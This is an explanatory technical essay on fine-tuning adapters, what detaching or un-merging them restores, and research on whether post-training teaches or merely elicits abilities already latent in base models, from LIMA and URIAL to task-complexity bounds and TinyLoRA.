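# Fine-tuning that unlocks capabilities a base model already has, and what detaching the update leaves behind

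## How adapters work and what a latent capability is

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained neural network on a narrower set of data or rewards. Developers use it to make a general language model better at a particular job, such as solving mathematics problems or sorting customers' messages. Training an adapter is a way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. The developer leaves the original network, called the base model, unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that modify its computations. The extra weights are stored in a separate file, so an operator can attach them to a deployed model and later detach them, which means running the base model without them.

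In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters of this kind for mathematical reasoning. Their base model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned to imitate the worked reasoning of a stronger model. It solved 7 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and 13 with the best adapter attached. Reproducing that adapter costs about $9 in computing. Because the change sits in an adapter, an operator can switch the added reasoning on and off without storing a second full model. If the operator switches it off and the score falls back to 7, the question is whether the ability is gone.

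Detaching the adapter removes its weights from the running model, but the base weights may already have held most of what the harder problems needed. In that case, the adapter only brought it out. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They hypothesise that the adapter mainly fits the model to the format of reasoning that earns rewards, without changing the underlying knowledge. If the adapter instead supplied the missing mathematics, detaching it removes that mathematics too. The score of 7 is consistent with both explanations.

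### How a model gets its weights

Pretraining builds the base model. A developer starts with random weights and runs a very large body of text through the network. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that came next. Nobody sorts the text into tasks, but arithmetic helps in predicting an arithmetic textbook and French helps in predicting a French novel, so pretraining can build abilities that no developer asked for and that ordinary prompts may never elicit. On one influential view, pretraining supplies nearly all the abilities a model will ever have.

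Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective and changes the data. The developer collects prompts *x* with example answers *y*, and training minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the examples, where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. Every token counts. If the example solution to a word problem opens with a pleasantry, training pushes the model towards the pleasantry as well as the algebra. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, make this point about SFT: a demonstration carries no mark showing which of its features matter for the task.

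Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with example answers. The model samples its own, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. In the setup that Morris and colleagues used for GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 mathematical word problems, the model wrote four answers to each problem and the reward depended on an exact match with the known result. In its simplest form the update follows the average of

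R(y) · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ∇ denotes the direction in which to move the weights. Practical versions compare each answer's reward with the average of its group. Either way, four wrong answers to a problem give the optimiser nothing to work with on that problem, since an answer the model never samples cannot earn a reward.

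### The low-rank update

SFT and RLVR both determine the training objective, but not which weights the optimiser may update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, the alternative that most adapters now follow.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that each multiply a list of internal values. LoRA freezes such a matrix *W* and learns a correction to it:

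W′ = W + AB

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. (Hu and colleagues swap the two letters and add a fixed scaling constant.) The rank, *r*, is small. The product *AB* is the same size as *W*, but only r × (d + k) numbers determine it. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, one for every 256 in the original. The adapter is less flexible than a full update, because every row of the correction has to be a weighted sum of the same eight rows.

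One of the thin matrices starts with random numbers and the other with zeros, so their product *AB* is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like its base. Training then changes only *A* and *B*. For GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues produced adapters of about 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapters would fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies of the model would need 35 terabytes.

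### Detaching an adapter, and subtracting one

While the adapter stays separate, the model passes each input *x* through two branches and adds the results, Wx + A(Bx). Detaching the adapter means skipping the second branch. Neither training nor deployment changed *W*, so the original matrix remains, bit for bit. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) formalizes this as an "unload" operation that takes the pair (θ, φ), the base weights and the removable ones, to (θ, ∅). The same weights run at the same numerical precision give the same output probabilities, so the divergence from the original model is zero. This is close to a tautology, but it distinguishes adapters from full fine-tuning, which overwrites θ and generally can't be undone without a saved copy.

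Detaching an adapter takes one command in ordinary software. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for a common library, lists commands to switch between several adapters, disable them all or delete one. It also describes an option to train whole layers, such as the output layer, alongside the adapter. An operator who uses that option also needs the original copies of those layers to fully restore the base model.

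*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a system that depends on keeping the adapter separate from the base model. It runs models of 35 billion weights from a solid-state drive, with the base compressed to 4 bits per weight and kept read-only. A 42-megabyte adapter makes up for accuracy lost to the compression and to a shortcut in how the model routes its computation. Each new version of the adapter runs on the same base, and updating it means swapping two files.

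An operator can also merge the adapter for speed, computing *W* + *AB* once and storing the result as an ordinary matrix. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Scale-QLoRA*, 2026) measured 24% more delay in generating text with a separate adapter, though in a single run. Hu and colleagues wrote that subtracting *AB* recovers *W*. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round weights to values they can store, so the result may differ from *W*.

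The common 16-bit format BF16 stores numbers in steps of 1/128 just above 1 and 1/256 just below it. If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the sum is less than half a step above 1, so the merged file still stores 1. Subtracting 0.003 to undo the merge then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961 because the steps below 1 are finer. The "restored" weight is wrong even though the merge never changed it. With a weight of 1.5, the same two operations would return exactly 1.5. These errors occur when a weight is near a change in step size, or when it is so much smaller than its update that rounding the sum discards the weight's last digits.

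How much of an update rounding removes depends on the update's size. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) examined a deliberately small adapter for a 120-billion-weight model. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of one BF16 step, and merging removed about two thirds of the update's length as a vector. The part that survived also pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity to the trained update of about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same direction. By those figures, an operator who subtracted the full adapter from the merged weights and kept the result at high precision would end up about 97% of the adapter's length away from the base weights, mostly because the subtraction would remove changes the merge never made. The adapter's length was less than a ten-thousandth of that of the weights it modified. Rounding the result back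 to BF16 would restore most weights, but not all, to their base values.

Coarser formats lose more of the update. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93% of the update disappeared, and none of the 4-bit values changed. Li and colleagues studied whether a merge can be reversed. In one kind of 4-bit merge, rounding maps many possible original values to the same stored code, so the base can't be recovered from the merged file. Their method changes only the scale factors that blocks of weights share. Subtracting the rounded change that the merge had applied restored all 6 gigabytes byte for byte, whereas subtracting the unrounded change learned in training left 0.61% of the scale bytes wrong. They acknowledge that keeping the base file and the adapter allows an exact rollback with either method.

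Small discrepancies of this kind can change a model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 trained adapters in merged and separate form on 3,406 prompts. The researchers decided in advance to trust a merged result only if the two forms agreed on at least 99% of answers and stayed within 0.02 of each other on three headline rates. Three of the 51 adapters passed. Most of the differences in overall rates were still small, so the rounding changed individual answers more than it changed scores. Subtracting an adapter imperfectly might well have the same effect, so reloading a copy of the original, if one is available, is a safer way to recover the base model.

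### Latent and absent abilities

Restoring the old weights returns the model to its old behaviour, but does not show how far that behaviour is from the ability the adapter provided.

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in its ordinary behaviour but that a small intervention brings out. Elicitation means bringing out such an ability, whether through a better prompt, more sampled answers, steering (adding a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs), or some fine-tuning. Teaching is fine-tuning that supplies task information the base model lacks. Fine-tuning to elicit and fine-tuning to teach use the same loss and possibly the same size of adapter, and the model's score before fine-tuning does not distinguish them either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a latent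 capability can look the same as an absent one to anyone who compares only demonstrated behaviour.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A test consists of 500 English nouns, each followed by an arrow, and the correct completion is the Welsh word. Two models score zero. The first had plenty of Welsh in its pretraining data but answers in French, and the second had no Welsh in its data. Both models then get a single example, *dog → ci*.

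One example may be enough for the model that already knows Welsh. If it could have answered in any of sixteen languages, all equally likely, the example rules out fifteen and so provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. The model already knew the other 499 words. Donoway and colleagues call this pattern "hypothesis collapse", in which one example picks out a rule from among those the model can already apply.

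The model that doesn't know Welsh has now seen the word for *dog*, but that doesn't help it translate *house*, so it has to see every word. If the examples are drawn at random, it needs an average of 500 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500), or about 3,400, to see all 500 words. Donoway and colleagues use this calculation, known as the coupon collector's problem, as a simplified picture of teaching. The model also needs far more information than one that already knows Welsh. Even if it had a list of the 500 Welsh words without their meanings, it would need log₂(500!) bits, or about 3,770, to match each word to its meaning.

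If we train an adapter for each model until it scores full marks, then detach both, both models drop back to exactly zero. They differ in how much information, data and computation it takes to bring the capability back to a stated score. This has to be measured for somebody who holds the base weights but not the adapter, since anyone with the adapter file can load it again. The model with Welsh needs one example, while the other needs the whole course of 3,400.

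The number of examples needed depends heavily on the stated score. For the model without Welsh, about 350 random examples are enough to cover half the words, a tenth of the number needed to cover the full list. One component of the cost can also be low when others are not. Anyone with the *Tina* base model and the published training data can rebuild the best adapter for $9, so recovery costs at most $9 in computing, whether the original training elicited the reasoning or taught it. A low computing cost therefore does not by itself show that an ability was latent.

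An adapter can also unlock some knowledge the model already has and teach it the rest. In a third hypothetical model, pretraining covered 400 of the 500 Welsh words. After the adapter is removed, one example brings the score back to 80%, but learning the other 100 words takes about 2,600 more examples.

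## The superficial alignment hypothesis

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, most fine-tuning does what the single Welsh example did for the model that already knew Welsh. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) calls this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It proposes that a model acquires what it knows and can do "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then shows it which formats to use with people. Alignment here means turning a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Developers usually do this with SFT followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. These later stages are together called post-training.

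*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis a dominant perspective on SFT. But researchers have used "superficial" to mean a change of style, a change near the network's output, or a change that takes few bits to describe, so evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, as they hypothesized, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they assembled 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the questions as much as they could but kept the answers in one style, that of a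 helpful assistant. Then they fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on this set alone, with no RLHF.

Crowd workers compared answers from the resulting model, LIMA, with those from other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those from a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

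Two smaller experiments test the hypothesis more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, and the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, stayed flat. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, which had contained only single questions and answers. The share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the change is large, and 30 examples seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

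All of these results measure whether a reader likes an open-ended answer, such as a trip itinerary or advice about a six-year-old who finds her classmates boring. Style counts for a lot in such answers. LIMA's evaluation did not separately test whether the model solved hard problems correctly.

### Three examples and no training

LIMA still changed the model's weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) asked how much of an assistant's behaviour requires any weight change.

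They began by comparing a base model, Llama-2-7B, with its official chat version, token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. The two models also diverged less later in an answer.

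These percentages do not show that the base model would have written the answer alone, because it was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. They also give every token equal weight, even though the digit that makes a worked sum right or wrong is only one token among a hundred.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the behaviour from a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of fixed text before each question. This text contains a description of a good assistant and three example questions with model answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, then lists its points and ends with a summary. One of the example questions is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer contains sympathy, an objection and a better suggestion.

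OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The Llama-2-7B base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt, close to the chat version's 4.47. With URIAL, two stronger base models outscored their officially fine-tuned versions, Mistral-7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2-70B by 4.74 to 4.67. Lin and colleagues warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

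The prompt did less well on MT-Bench, a harder test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, with each reply scored out of ten. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on this test and found that the prompted base model averaged lower than the official assistant in all nine pairs they compared. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the opening question, against the assistant's 8.96, but only 5.04 on the follow-up, against 9.03. Part of the follow-up gap came from the prompt, since URIAL's three examples contain no follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its official assistant's 7.73.

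They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing tokens. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on opening questions, against 7.00 with the full prompt. The three examples therefore contributed less than they first seemed to, and the base model was even closer to being an assistant than Lin and colleagues had supposed, as one would expect if the hypothesis were true.

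### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of recall. The scores followed a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The formula gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 1.35.

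That is far from LIMA's plateau, though the law can't hold indefinitely, because it would predict a score above 100% past about 280,000 examples. The law also varies greatly between tasks. For the same model on coding, b = 23.43, so ten times the data multiplies the score by only 1.10, which a supporter of the hypothesis could fairly call a plateau.

In the comparison most damaging to LIMA's evidence, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study, and preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. Such a judge can evidently prefer a well-presented wrong answer, so LIMA's win rates are weak evidence of mathematical ability.

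To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. The researchers concluded that post-training helps a model improve its reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". The second possibility is elicitation, and falling errors are consistent with both, so these results don't settle whether the GSM8K examples taught the model mathematics or brought out an ability it already had.

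The supporting statistics are also weaker than they look. The total number of mistakes in mathematics correlated with reasoning errors at an r² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but also with formatting errors at 0.93, and the error analysis covered only four stages of training. In a later summary of the work, Raghavendra wrote that many capabilities of base models are hidden and hard to use, which makes it hard to say whether a model has learned one.

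The same study tested the other half of the hypothesis, that knowledge comes from pretraining. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote a direct question and a harder one about each. The direct question might be which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one might be who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a copy that they had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions containing no recent news. At that point, the base model answered 12 of the harder questions correctly and the copy answered 27. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on the events, the base model answered 37 and the copy answered 55.

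Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, which contradicts the hypothesis if "almost entirely" is taken strictly. Raghavendra and colleagues also concluded that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new facts. Their figures support this less well, because fine-tuning on events added 25 correct answers for the base model and 28 for the prepared copy, so most of the gap between them existed beforehand. The benefit is much clearer when the event appears in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 correct answers and the prepared copy 44. Reasoning practice seems to have helped the model use a fact in its prompt more than store a new one.

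### Retraining only the last layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) located superficial knowledge in a language model's last step, where the model multiplies an internal state *h* by an output matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. They froze everything before that step and trained only a correction to the matrix, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They fitted ΔW to the next-token probabilities of the chat version of the same model. This correction can raise some tokens' scores relative to others, but it can't change the computation that produced *h*.

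On safety, the correction matched the chat versions. The base Llama-2 models gave the most harmful grade of answer to at least 66% of dangerous requests, and the correction brought this to zero. On GSM8K it closed part of the gap, raising Llama-2-7B from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, it recovered 58% of the improvement. It recovered less in other families, about a quarter for Mistral-7B and 38% for a small Qwen model. Correcting the output layer therefore does yield some reasoning gains.

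One of their examples shows where the partial gain comes from. When asked for the total cost of several dozen pastries, the base Llama model just added the three prices per dozen. The corrected model started with "To find the total cost" and worked through the items one at a time. Each line it wrote became input for the next, so a change of style led to a better method. It got all three subtotals right but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894, while the chat model gave the correct total, 694. Getting that one digit right takes arithmetic that the last layer can't do.

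Chen and colleagues also learned a variant of the correction from the token scores of the 7-billion-parameter Llama and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter model, raising its GSM8K score from 6.6% to 16.8%. This suggests that the correction captures a way of laying out answers that both models can use.

However, a base model may still have a latent capability that the last layer can't bring out. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. In the base version of OLMo 2, a linear classifier could perfectly separate true from false statements using the model's internal state, but the model itself answered "False" almost every time. SFT largely fixed this, raising the model's sensitivity from 0.80 to 3.36 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 4.54 was the maximum.

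To find where the repair was, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. A hybrid with 8 base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above judged the statements as well as the fine-tuned model. With 16 base layers at the bottom, the repair disappeared. Training had changed the middle of the network to use information the base model already represented. Such a change would count as deep under Chen and colleagues' test, even though training may have added little that the model lacked.

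### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answered these objections with a new definition. They define a task T as a set of inputs, the probability of meeting each one, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. Then:

C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

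C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also read a model's weights, θ

C(T_δ) is presumably enormous for school mathematics at a high score, because the program has to contain knowledge of English, a way to plan a solution and the rules of arithmetic. If a model's weights already hold all that, C(T_δ | θ) may be small. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks.

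No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote working programs of three types and used their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length.

Data programs contain compressed training examples. When such a program runs, it unpacks the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. The compression uses the model's predictions. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A good model can therefore store ordinary text in very few bits. The researchers' largest training set, an extended version of GSM8K with 395,000 problems, compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or some 76 bits per problem.

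Adapter programs contain trained LoRA weights. Each weight counts as 16 bits, except in a variant that learns to store weights at lower precision. Prompt programs leave the model's weights unchanged and contain a compressed prompt with a few examples and, in some cases, a URIAL-style explanation of the task. The researchers also count the Python script that runs each program, but not standard software libraries.

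They tested three models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3, each at the end of its first stage of pretraining. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. Short programs raised these scores greatly. The translation scores in the table are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
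|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 × 10⁶ | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU (22.6 without help) |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 58.4% (its best) |

The shortest programs on these curves were mostly prompt programs, the mid-length ones data programs, and the longest adapter programs. LIMA's thousand examples, URIAL's prompt and LoRA's low-rank matrices can therefore all be compared by program length.

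The definition also accommodates the rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues found, since a higher δ may need a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that superficial knowledge need not be limited to what a linear layer can read. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, they got programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. A change confined to the output layer can still take a long program to describe because the layer has so many weights. The output matrix of Llama-2-7B, for instance, has about 131 million, so storing a 16-bit correction to each takes 2.1 billion bits.

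The reply to Raghavendra and colleagues has a drawback. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score should count as superficial, so they set no threshold. Without one, no single curve can refute the hypothesis, but the curves do provide a bound for each model, task and score.

### What the lengths leave out

An upper bound is much better evidence that a short program is enough than that a long one is necessary. A 4,358-bit program that reaches 72.2% shows that the complexity at that score is at most 4,358 bits, and finding a shorter program would only strengthen the hypothesis. The claim that a pretrained model needs a very long program is weaker, because it depends on nobody having found a shorter one.

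SmolLM3's figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits looks especially loose. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program that reached the plateau was almost certainly a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The researchers made that copy by training on a dataset that compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program with the dataset and the exact training recipe could in principle rebuild the copy at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar criticism of another group, which had compressed a fine-tuning update to one bit per weight.

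At the other end of the scale, the script takes up most of the program. A prompt program's script is about 3,700 bits long. If the 4,358-bit program was of this type, as most of the shortest ones were, only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes, remain for the prompt. A different programming language would change these totals, since task complexity is independent of the machine only up to an added constant, and that constant could easily exceed 4,358 bits. Still, 82 bytes are too few to hold a method of solving word problems, so Olmo3-32B must already have had one.

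The lengths also exclude the work of finding the program. The researchers had full training sets to draw on, tried many settings and kept the best results. A six-digit code for a safe contains only 20 bits of information, but a person who doesn't know it may need a million attempts. Anyone who wants to recover a capability has to do the search as well, so a short program alone doesn't make recovery easy.

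The results for post-trained models need the most caution. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the finished versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B and found that programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made hardly any difference. They describe this as post-training collapsing the complexity of the task. But the post-training data for both models included material built from the GSM8K training set and from the rules of IFEval, the instruction-following test they used. A model already trained on GSM8K problems gains less from a program that contains more of them. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains the result, and they ran two more tasks, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, to separate the effects.

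The comparison also covers more than post-training. SmolLM3 went through another 3.2 trillion tokens of large-scale training between the two checkpoints, two fifths as many as in the first stage. Its best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program for the earlier checkpoint came close to the higher score, not even full fine-tuning on 395,000 problems. Better programs might exist, but this evidence suggests the later training added something the first stage had not supplied.

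The other half of the definition, C(T_δ) without a model, has no useful estimate. But the researchers showed that the same methods got Olmo3-7B to at most 1.1% on GSM8K when its weights were random, which makes it very plausible that pretraining supplies most of what the task needs. Random weights reached 26.6% on IFEval, but some of that test's instructions, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy by writing nonsense.

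### The form that survives

The hypothesis is too strong as Zhou and colleagues first stated it. Fine-tuning can add facts, and mathematics scores keep rising long after a model has learned the format. But a short program can take some pretrained models most of the way to their best score on a demanding task, which means the weights already hold nearly all the information needed for the score it reaches. This narrower claim is specific to a model, a task and a score. It is well supported for Olmo3-32B on GSM8K at 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program almost three hundred times as long, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no program of any length that did substantially better.

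An adapter that brought Olmo3-32B to 72% on GSM8K could be many megabytes and expensive to train, yet add very little to what the base model already had. If an operator detached it, a 4,358-bit program could bring the base model back to the same score. No such program is known for an adapter that reached 90%, so how much the base model contributed would be an open question.

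## How few parameters and examples can unlock a capability

Most adapters are far larger than they need to be, so their size is a poor measure of how much the base model lacked. Researchers have estimated this better by shrinking the adapter until it stops working, and by counting the bits a model takes in from its training examples before it can do the task.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models without adjusting the weights one by one. They trained a short list of numbers, *z*, and used a fixed random table, *P*, to spread each number over all the weights:

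θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. If *z* has 200 entries, training can move the model in only 200 randomly chosen directions, out of hundreds of millions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of entries with which training reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score with only 207 trained parameters when judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and with 774 when judging whether two Quora questions are duplicates. RoBERTa-Base, about a third of the size, needed 896 for each task. The number needed also fell as pretraining went on, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies most of what such tasks need. The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds because it is a share of the score, not of the improvement from fine-tuning. On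 the paraphrase test, a model that calls every pair a match is right about two thirds of the time.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, use geometry to explain why searching in random directions can find useful weights. In three-dimensional space, a line drawn in a random direction almost always meets a given plane, which puts one constraint on a point, but almost always misses a given line, which puts two. The weights that do a task well form a region that is narrow in some directions, which act as constraints, and wide in the others. A random search space will usually reach this region once it has about as many dimensions as the region has constraints.

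Intrinsic dimension therefore measures how many constraints training has to satisfy from a given starting point. Cheng and colleagues add that it depends on both how far away the good region is and where that region lies relative to the curvature of the loss. It also depends on the training data. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several ways of writing out solutions to GSM8K problems, using Gemma-3 models and adapters of 20 or 30 sizes, and found that the more effective styles needed fewer parameters. The same model can thus appear closer to or further from an ability depending on how the examples are written.

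### Parameters chosen at random

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, asked how few parameters need to be trained to elicit a capability. They trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and task types, including for reasoning models.

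A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fits the relationship between score and parameter count. For example, a curve plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. It wouldn't reach 99% until about 130,000 parameters, so the last few points of a score can require far more parameters than all the rest.

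These counts are upper bounds, since someone who chose the parameters carefully might need fewer. They also don't show what improved when half the gap was recovered. A pretrained model may score badly because it keeps generating text after the answer or puts the answer in the wrong place, and training a handful of parameters may be enough to fix that. If so, recovering the first half of the gap would mostly be a matter of fixing the format, and recovering the ability itself would take more parameters.

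### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to train fewer.

TinyLoRA begins by splitting a weight matrix into simple pieces, a procedure called singular value decomposition. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a strength, and adds it to the output along another direction. The method keeps the two strongest pieces,

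W ≈ UΣVᵀ,

where *V* holds the two input directions, Σ the two strengths and *U* the two output directions. All of these stay frozen. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, places a small trainable matrix *R* between them, so that W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. With two pieces, *R* has four entries. They can make a piece stronger or weaker, or connect the input direction of one to the output direction of the other.

TinyLoRA doesn't train even those four entries freely. It builds *R* from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only the amount of each:

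W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

If *u* is 1, a single number, v₁, controls the whole change to the matrix, and many matrices can share that number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. The count of 13 probably comes from giving one number to each group of 16 matrices, since dividing 196 by 16 gives 12 full groups and one partial group.

An adapter built this way can only change a matrix's output along the two directions the matrix uses most strongly. Its 13 parameters take up 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Nothing else needs to be stored, because a fixed procedure generates the random matrices and the rest comes from the base model. Those 26 bytes can hold almost none of the mathematics the adapted model does.

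Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. They report that its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters, and to 95% when they trained 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points.

The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. It lists the smaller 3-billion-weight model at 76.0%. If 88.2% is the right baseline, training the 13 parameters added about 3 points rather than 15. The 88.2% figure comes from another research group's evaluation, so different prompts or scoring might explain some of the discrepancy.

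GSM8K is too easy for this model to show much improvement. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on 8,523 harder problems, and the gains were larger on harder tests. The scores below are percentages.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
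| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Based on the averages, training 13 parameters recovered 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. These percentages are approximate because the top and bottom rows again come from the other group's evaluation.

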